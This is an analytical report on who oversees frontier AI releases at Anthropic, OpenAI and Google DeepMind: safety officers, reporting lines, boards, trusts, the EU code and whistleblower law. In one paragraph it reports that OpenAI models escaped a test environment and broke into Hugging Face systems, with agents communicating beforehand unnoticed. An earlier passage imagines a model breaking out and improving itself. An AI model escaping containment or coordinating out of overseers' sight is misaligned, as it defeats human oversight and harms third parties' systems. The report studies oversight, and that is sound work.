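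A busy executive may also have too little time for the job. When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling, which suggests it expected someone else to do much of the daily work. The profile describes Kaplan as "overseeing safety assessments before each model release", which is more than the policy clearly requires of an RSO. An officer who also runs a research division may depend heavily on what the assessors choose to tell him.

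Anthropic's policy requires only that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) be "a designated member of staff", not a founder or even an executive. If Kaplan left, Anthropic could give the post to a middle manager, who would have the same written powers but much less ability to use them. Much of the RSO's influence today therefore comes from Kaplan's own standing at the company and would not pass to a successor.

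Anthropic has other senior safety staff who have no role in the approval rules. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called Evan Hubinger the company's alignment lead in September 2026. Who Hubinger reports to is not public. The policy gives his post no say over a release, although his team's findings could matter a great deal to those who do have a say.

### OpenAI: safety moves under research

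OpenAI has had two senior safety posts. The head of Preparedness led the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The head of safety systems had a broader job that included safeguards and the training of models to behave well.

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team in late 2023. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. Candela left the post in late March 2025 to work on healthcare applications, describing himself as an intern in his new role.

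OpenAI announced neither departure, according to Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter that reported on Candela's move in April 2025. The Basel Committee advises banks to announce the removal of a chief risk officer. There is no sign that either man was forced out for raising objections, but this is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI did not announce the changes.

OpenAI did not immediately announce a successor to Candela. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had by then chaired the group for about two months. The spokesperson said that in practice Agarwal ran all the governance work, including the judgements about which safeguards a model needed.

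The SAG's leadership rotates in one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Agarwal's first term would have ended in early 2026, unless the leadership extended it. Rotation can keep the company from adopting one person's blind spots, but a chair may have to leave soon after learning which test results to distrust and which executives to press.

In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still listed the head of Preparedness, without naming the holder, among the people who could propose changes to the document.

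A larger change came two months later. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report of 10 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head in 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the newly created post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

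Reports differed on what happened to Heidecke's old post. In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, published on the technology site Engadget, Chen (2026) wrote that an executive role in charge of both research and safety was replacing it. Stan reported that the post remained, one level below Glaese, which fits better with OpenAI's reference to Jain in August as its head of safety.

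According to these statements, the specialists in charge of particular risks, such as biological weapons, report to Jain, whose teams report to Glaese. Glaese presumably reports to Mark Chen, and Chen presumably reports to Sam Altman, the chief executive. If so, three managers stand between OpenAI's lead on biological risk and Altman, and two of them are also responsible for research.

Under the Preparedness Framework, these managers cannot formally stop a warning from reaching the top, because test results go to the SAG and its recommendations go to Altman or his delegate. But managers usually influence their staff's pay, promotion and workload, and a specialist may have to write an alarming report about a new model that her superior's superior helped to build. Jain's position was particularly delicate in July, since an interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid fights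 with the people who will make the appointment. OpenAI did not use the word "interim" in August, but it didn't announce that the search was over either.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, while preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had described the change as "streamlining". *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the report, saying that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) carried the same story but was also second-hand, so it adds little evidence.

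On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial to her own story.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and Constantin noted that this arrangement was not in dispute. They differ on whether those leaders and their staff still count as a team. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, yet it still had a post called head of Preparedness a year later. A "team" at OpenAI may therefore be a department with its own head or a set of specialists who work in different places.

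It matters more who is responsible for combining the findings. Constantin concluded that no single team had a full view of the risks any more. Suppose a new model is slightly better than the last one at biology, hacking and AI research. Each specialist might find the change in their own field tolerable, while someone who looked at all three might worry about a model that can break out of its test environment and improve itself. A head of Preparedness could work full-time on that combined assessment. After the change, Jain is the first person up the reporting chain who oversees all three leaders, and she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The SAG can also compare the risks, but it depends on the reports it receives.

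Even if the Financial Times' account is right, OpenAI's safety staff lost no formal right to block a model, because the Preparedness team never had one. But they may have lost authority in practice, because an executive finds it easier to ignore three specialists with partial warnings than one department head who has put the warnings together. Specialists may give better warnings than a generalist on a narrow question, such as one about a pathogen, but someone still has to combine their answers.

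### Google DeepMind: councils led by executives

Google DeepMind has spread responsibility across councils. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2 April 2025) describes two of them. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed the risks of AGI and recommended safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advised research and product teams on the highest-impact work. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility. Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah, who wrote the description with Legg and the security executive Four Flynn, led technical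 safety teams at the time.

Like Kaplan, Legg was a founder with a senior scientific post, so he had standing with his colleagues but little independence from their work. Under Anthropic's policy, however, the RSO approves decisions, whereas Legg's council made recommendations.

Ibrahim was also chief operating officer, the kind of second job that the Basel Committee warns banks about. A chief operating officer has to keep an organization running and on schedule, and a safety review can get in the way of that. But she could probably get a project changed with one instruction, which a safety researcher could not. King's title covered only responsibility, so Google DeepMind may have paired them to combine Ibrahim's authority with King's focus. Dragan and colleagues did not explain what happened if the co-chairs disagreed.

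Legg and Ibrahim presumably reported to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who presumably answers to Alphabet's chief executive because he heads a division. Dragan and colleagues described no direct line from either council to Alphabet's board. So a warning from one of Dragan's or Shah's teams would have had to pass through Google DeepMind's management and then Google's to reach the directors, unless someone bypassed those managers.

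These names are also weak evidence of who approves a model in December 2026. In its February 2026 report, Google said that a Launch Review forum makes that decision, but did not say whether Legg, Ibrahim or King belonged to it. The forum might be the same people under another name, or the two councils might have no part in approvals.

The table lists each post and the date of the most recent evidence for it. "Stated" means that the reporting line comes from the company or from a press report of a company memo.

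| Company | Post and holder | In post since | Superior | Other job | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO: Jared Kaplan | October 2024 | Chief executive (inferred) | Chief science officer; co-founder | June 2026 |
| | Alignment lead: Evan Hubinger | Unknown | Unknown | None known | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Vice-president of research and safety: Mia Glaese | July 2026 | Chief research officer (inferred) | Research leadership is part of the post | July 2026 |
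| | Head of safety: Saachi Jain | July 2026, at first as interim | Glaese (stated for the safety teams) | None known | August 2026 |
| | SAG chair: Sandhini Agarwal | About February 2025, for one year | Company leadership (inferred) | Ran governance work | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council: Shane Legg | Unknown | Demis Hassabis (inferred) | Chief AGI scientist; co-founder | April 2025 |
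| | Responsibility and Safety Council: Lila Ibrahim, co-chair | Unknown | Demis Hassabis (inferred) | Chief operating officer | April 2025 |
| | Responsibility and Safety Council: Helen King, co-chair | Unknown | Unknown | Senior director of responsibility | April 2025 |

### What the European Union asks companies to assign

The European Union has a standard for who should be responsible for what. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three companies signed it. The code's chapter on safety and security asks them to assign four responsibilities for "systemic" risks, its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models:

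- Oversight means supervising how the company manages the risks. It belongs with a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks directly. It belongs with executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring includes carrying out risk assessments and checking that the process works. It belongs with at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
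- Assurance means telling the overseers whether the whole system is adequate. It belongs with someone like the head of internal audit.

The code also says that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not run research or product development. A company that follows this model is presumed to have met the code's requirement. A company can use another structure if it can show that responsibilities are clear, so the separation is closer to a strong recommendation than a ban. The code also asks companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

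In section 6 of its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assigns responsibility to companies and names no officer. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions.

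This identifies the company a regulator can write to or penalize, but not a person whose job is at stake if the risk assessment is poor. The Irish board fills the code's oversight role, but section 6 doesn't show who fills the other three roles. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it keeps for EU purposes, so the full version may name them.

The rules for changing the document suggest that OpenAI's legal department has more control than its safety staff over what the company promises its regulators. The SAG, the executive leadership and the heads of safety systems, Preparedness, security, compliance and legal affairs may all propose changes. OpenAI's lawyers then run the process and decide which changes are necessary. The company presents important changes to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight",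 a phrase that doesn't clearly give either body a right to refuse them.

OpenAI's July reorganization and Anthropic's choice of RSO have the same weakness when judged by the code's model. Glaese runs both research and safety, so she fits the description of a risk owner and could not also be the separate executive who monitors. The same is probably true of Kaplan, who is chief science officer, and was probably true of McCandlish, who was chief technology officer. Each company may have given the monitoring role to someone else, perhaps a compliance chief. But Kaplan is no more separate from research than Glaese is. His advantages over her are that he has a written right to approve decisions and probably reports directly to the chief executive.

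### Separate safety teams and safety inside research

There is a serious case for OpenAI's merger of safety with research, though critics tend to treat it as a demotion of safety. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model hears about a new ability weeks before a formal test would detect it. She can suggest a change to the training while it is still easy to make, and she may be able to fix a problem that an outside team could only report.

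Separate safety teams can end up without information or resources. OpenAI created a separate Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Its independence did little to help because it didn't control a budget. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both its leaders left.

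The case for separating the safety team from research is that people find it hard to judge their own work and harder to criticize their superior's. A research chief has a schedule to keep and takes pride in her model. If the safety team reports to her, she can cut its staff, give it other tasks or persuade it that a worrying result needs one more test. She may do all this in good faith. A separate team can take its findings to someone who did not build the model.

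Aghion and Tirole's model helps show what a company gains and loses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a separate safety team with limited access to the research understands an AI model's dangers 50% of the time, and a busy executive above it understands them 20% of the time. The executive decides on her own knowledge in 20% of cases and follows the team in 40% (0.8 × 0.5). In the other 40%, neither understands the danger.

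In the next example, the team moves into research, under an executive who knows the model well. The team understands the danger in 90% of cases and the executive in 60%. She relies on her own view in that 60%. In another 36% (0.4 × 0.9), the team understands the danger and she doesn't, so she follows the team. That leaves only 4% of cases in which neither understands the danger.

On these figures, the executive is uninformed much less often after the merger, the team has slightly less influence, and she decides three times as many cases on her own judgement. This is very good if she cares about safety as much as the team does, but bad if she tends to explain dangers away, because she now knows enough to do so convincingly. A company's safety culture matters more after a merger because there is less formal structure to rely on if the research leadership changes its mind about safety.

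A company can use different arrangements for different kinds of safety work. Banks make lenders and traders manage their own risks and have a separate department check their work, and the EU code follows the same pattern. An AI company could keep the people who design tests and safeguards inside research and give the final assessment to someone outside it. The arguments for integration mostly apply to the people who design the tests and safeguards. Someone who only judges whether the evidence is good enough needs access to the researchers but doesn't need to report to their boss.

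OpenAI has part of this structure in the SAG, whose members come from different parts of the company and whose recommendations bypass the research managers. The importance of the July merger therefore depends partly on where the SAG's current chair sits in the company. If the chair works outside Glaese's organization, Altman still gets a second view of the evidence. If the chair also reports to Glaese, then Glaese oversees both the people who write the safety reports and the person who leads their review. At Anthropic, the officer who weighs the internal criticism of each Risk Report is also a research leader.

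## Who can overrule the chief executive under charters and filings

If the chief executive wants to launch a model that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers unsafe, the officer or group needs support from a body with authority over him. A board of directors, a trust or a controlling nonprofit can help only if it has the power to change his decision, hears about the dispute in time and has a reason to oppose management.

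OpenAI has the most explicit arrangement, because a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's trust has no general right to halt releases, but it chooses most of the company's directors. Alphabet's board can overrule anyone at Google DeepMind, though it has no special duty to put safety first.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic described its governance in its Form S-1 of 26 October 2026, the filing required before a company sells shares to the American public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company soon amended the filing to add third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 18 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it priced the shares at $83. Anthropic (2026)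 completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares two days later, so the governance structure in the filing should now be in force.

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
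| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Existing trustees appoint new ones. When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in June 2026, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

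The trustees' check on the chief executive is indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out that under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they think a launch is reckless, they can advise the directors or replace the ones they chose. They can stop the launch themselves only by withholding approval in the one case where the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) calls for it.

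The trust is meant to make up for a weakness in the law on public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance profit against the public interest, but under Delaware law, which governs the company, an informed and disinterested decision meets this duty unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A director can therefore vote either to delay or to launch a profitable model without fear of a successful lawsuit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the law permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them directly accountable to it. Directors appointed by the trust at least answer to people who won't profit from a launch.

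The founders hold the Class F share as a group, through a company whose only members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that issuing more stock can't dilute the share's 50.1%, and that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

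Kaplan, who is probably still the RSO, is therefore one of seven people with a say in how the founders vote. He would keep that say if he gave up the safety post, and a successor who was not a founder would not get it. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, but has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, published two days after it came out. The employees' say presumably comes from their Class E votes. If his reading is right, the founders' 50.1% is not enough, and they would also need support from employees. Anthropic's safety staff would vote as employees, and their expertise would give them no extra say.

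From the start, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the design. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The lawyers presented this power to change the terms as a failsafe for investors against trustees who misused their position, and called the trust a modest experiment.

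The critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from the same provision that stockholders might never need to use their power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything stockholders disliked. That worry now applies to the founders and employees. But attempting an override also has drawbacks for the founders, who would have to ask thousands of employees to help defeat a body that Anthropic created as a check on itself, shortly after describing it to investors as a safeguard. Trustees who have other careers and hold no stock have little to lose by forcing the founders to attempt an override.

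### A vote between the trust's directors and the founders

Suppose the chief executive wants to launch Heron, the hypothetical model with borderline results in biology, in three weeks. The RSO refuses to approve it, and the matter goes to a full board of seven. The four directors chosen by the trust vote to delay, and the three whom the founders can elect vote to launch.

The delay passes by four votes to three. Under Delaware law the board directs the company's business, so the chief executive has to wait, and the board could dismiss him if he didn't. The founders' majority among stockholders doesn't let them overturn the delay, because stockholders don't vote on product launches and the Class F share gives them no power to remove or replace the trust's directors.

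The founders could still persuade one of the trust's four directors to change sides, which would reverse the result. They could also ask the trustees to replace a director, or threaten to resign. They could try to override the trust with the employees' help, but they would struggle to do that in three weeks. For a short delay, the trust's directors would probably prevail as long as all four kept opposing the founders.

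A vacancy on the board could change the outcome, because Anthropic gives the trust a majority of the *authorized* seats, some of which may be empty at any given time. If only three of the trust's directors were in office, the vote would be three to three, the motion to delay would fail, and the chief executive's plan would go ahead.

The majority could also favour speed. If the founders wanted to pause but the trust's directors thought a rival would take Anthropic's customers, those directors could use the same four votes to order the launch. The trust gives control to people without a financial stake, who may or may not be more cautious than the founders.

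The biggest uncertainty in the example is whether the dispute would reach the board. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. That leaves the RSP, a company policy that the board can change, as the more specific guide to a launch.

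The chair of a board usually has a lot of influence over its agenda, and Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. An RSO who lost an argument with Dario Amodei would want a director outside the founding group to raise the matter. Risk Reports eventually reach the directors and trustees, but often after customers have started using the models they cover. The trust's lawyers also described a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but this is of little use if management launches a model without asking the board.

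The trustees may also struggle to judge what they receive. Anthropic intends them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled. Bernanke held one, and Lichtenberg described the other three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on security. None of them has made a career mainly in AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

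That may be enough for some disputes. A physicist can tell whether a test had too few participants, and a former central banker knows how people under pressure talk themselves into risks. But on most technical questions the trustees will depend on somebody else's summary. They would do better to hear from the staff who criticized a Risk Report as well as the executives who approved it. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also thought the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees could protect Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

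Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would gain power if the founders left. Mowshowitz expects that the trust would run the company once the founders' special share lapsed. For now, the founders and the trust each control part of the board, and the safety staff do best when the two agree.

### OpenAI's nonprofit committee can halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special share, called Class N, that lets it appoint and remove every director of the business. Anthropic uses the same name for stock without votes. The Foundation also owns about 26% of OpenAI, but Aguilar and Bracy (2026) noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it could sell that whole stake and still control the board.

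OpenAI made a series of promises to keep this control meaningful when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions. OpenAI set these out in a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware put its version in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, went through the commitments one by one. Several of them matter to a safety researcher who has lost an argument with management:

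- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how the company develops and releases models. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
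- The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a release.
- The chair of the SSC sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost.

These commitments are stronger than Anthropic's in two respects. OpenAI's charter forbids directors to consider the money a delay would cost when they decide a safety question, while Anthropic's directors may give it some weight. The SSC can also stop a particular model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds, whereas Anthropic's trustees generally have to work through the directors they choose.

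The Preparedness Framework lets Sam Altman or his delegate reject the SAG's advice, but it predates the restructuring and does not reflect the SSC's power to stop him. If the SAG recommended a delay and Altman refused, the SSC could impose it. OpenAI's safety staff have fewer rights inside the company than Anthropic's RSO, but the SSC gives them a stronger potential ally above it.

The exact extent of the committee's power is unclear. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition that campaigned for state intervention, complained that OpenAI's articles of incorporation leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. In an earlier analysis, Not For Private Gain quoted the attorneys general as including "all actions and decisions of the members of the Safety and Security Committee" among these decisions. That helps determine when directors must ignore profit, because it covers anything the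 committee takes up, but it doesn't establish which company actions need the committee's approval. The contract might, but OpenAI has not published it.

If OpenAI's executives wanted to begin a risky training run, they could argue that it was a research decision, and the SSC could reply that it concerned safety and demand a halt. An outsider could not check who was right without seeing the contract. A public release is a much clearer case because the commitments mention it explicitly.

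Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He has the background to question a test result himself, which few directors of large companies could do. The other members in October 2025 included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

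He is also more independent than his colleagues. In September 2026, every other Foundation board member listed by Not For Private Gain, including Altman, was also a director of the company. On the Foundation's board, they supervise decisions they may have helped make as company directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

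OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring it would appoint a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and it appears to have done so. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He gives the Foundation another director who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical grounds and has no seat on the company's board to protect.

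The committee's main weakness is its access to information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. In September the Foundation didn't yet have a chief executive. The campaigners had only public information, so the committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't mentioned. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His testimony suggests that the committee gets most of its evidence from the people it oversees.

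OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May but had not understood the significance. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the attack, when an order to stop the tests could have prevented it.

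OpenAI may have to answer some of these questions before it sells shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had submitted an S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided when to sell shares. OpenAI does not appear to have published the filing by early December. American rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special share and the committee's contract will survive the sale.

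### Alphabet's board and Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, unlike Amodei and Altman, reports to another chief executive, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai. Pichai can overrule him on any launch, and Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai. Neither Pichai nor the board needs a special class of stock or an agreement with a state official to do so. If a safety researcher convinced Pichai that a Gemini model was dangerous, he could stop it quickly.

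Pichai may be harder to convince because he answers for the revenue from the products that use Gemini. The board has many other businesses to watch. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation with no stated public purpose for its directors to weigh. The directors can delay a dangerous model, since a disaster would damage Alphabet, but they have to justify the delay as good for the company and its stockholders. If the public would bear most of the harm and Alphabet would get most of the gain, the directors' legal duty gives safety staff a weaker argument than the duties at Anthropic and OpenAI do.

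Alphabet's founders also have more control over its board than Anthropic's founders have over theirs. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Class B, and at the end of 2024 they held slightly more than half of all the votes. They can in effect choose the entire board, whereas Anthropic's founders can fill only three of seven seats. Page and Brin have the most power to restrain Google DeepMind, but Brin has a personal interest in its main product, Gemini, which he has worked on since 2023.

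Some of Alphabet's directors sit with senior managers on the Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, which gives them a regular reason to think about the dangers of very capable AI. A warning discussed there would reach at least part of the board without passing through Pichai. But the council only makes recommendations, and Google has not said whether safety researchers can put a subject on its agenda.

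After the sale to Google, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, that would have limited Google's control over their most powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to it. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain two years later made a separation even harder.

### Who could enforce these arrangements

Anthropic's stockholders can sue on the company's behalf if its directors fail to balance profit against the public interest. For a listed public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires the stockholders who sue to own, together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 of Anthropic's billions of shares, so plenty of investment funds would qualify. Winning the suit would be much harder, because courts defer to directors who made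 an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

The right to sue may also belong to the wrong people from a safety researcher's point of view. A stockholder could just as well sue the directors for giving too little weight to profit when they delayed a launch, while people who fear harm from the model but own no stock cannot bring such a case. Investors can also sue under securities law over a misleading prospectus. That should discourage Anthropic from misdescribing its safety rules, but it wouldn't stop the company from openly weakening them later.

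Two state attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments, even though they own no stock, and OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of its special share. These rules give safety researchers some protection against OpenAI quietly removing the SSC's powers.

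The officials can insist that the SSC keep its right to halt releases, but the commitments don't let them make it halt a particular model's release. They are also elected politicians with large offices to run, and they may not hear about a dispute inside OpenAI until it is over. In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy wrote that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they didn't report what it was about.

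Alphabet has made no comparable commitment that an outsider can enforce. Its stockholders can sue over serious failures of oversight, and these lawsuits can change how the board works. In 2025, to settle a lawsuit over its antitrust troubles, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. But stockholders brought that case after regulators had already pursued the company, and a similar lawsuit over an AI model would most likely follow an accident.

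### Whether a board has overruled management on safety

Corporate filings don't reliably show how often anyone uses these powers. A director might privately threaten to vote against a launch, or a chief executive might drop a plan because he expected to lose the vote, and neither would normally appear in an S-1. Board minutes are private, so the best evidence comes from the rare occasions when someone has to testify.

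Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for data had also led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, called this encouraging.

Kolter's account, as the campaigners quoted it, is the strongest evidence from any of the three companies that a body above the chief executive has delayed a model, but it is weaker evidence that the body overruled him. If management accepted both requests without an argument, it may have known that the committee could insist, or it may have been willing to wait anyway. The quoted account omits which models he meant and how long the delays lasted.

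OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Fortune cited reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but Stokel-Walker noted that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust and did not find that safety had prompted it. The episode is therefore a doubtful example of a board acting on safety, but it does show that directors with formal authority to remove a chief executive can lack the power to make their decision last.

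The SSC's power to delay a single model may be more useful in practice than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because using it is much less disruptive. Employees who would resign over the dismissal of a popular leader are unlikely to resign over a two-week launch delay.

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust or its directors stopping a launch that management wanted, or of Alphabet's board doing so at Google DeepMind. Anthropic directors who tried would face a problem like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. They would be opposing the company's founders, and employees who might side with the founders also hold votes that could help override the trust.

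## How an employee can take a safety concern higher

Employees at all three companies can report a broken safety rule to someone other than their manager. Each company accepts anonymous reports and promises not to punish the people who make them. The companies differ in who reads a report, what that person must do about it and how soon a director learns of it.

Nadia, an invented employee, tests models for biological risks. Two days before the launch of Heron, the hypothetical model with borderline results in biology, she discovers that nobody has run a test the company's rules require. Her manager says the schedule leaves no time for it. Nadia wants someone more senior to know before the launch.

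### What the law requires of all three companies

California adopted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, and all three very probably meet the conditions by now. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

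Under California law, any employee can report a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a superior, and the company may not retaliate. SB 53 makes this right more useful to safety staff because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the missing test is part of that framework, skipping it is a violation, and Nadia could report it whatever her job was.

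SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nadia almost certainly qualifies, but it is unclear how many of her colleagues do. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In New York, by comparison, an employee can report a risk of significant harm to one person.

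A large developer must give these covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the company to update an employee who makes a report every month on its investigation and on what it has done. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing, though the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing it.

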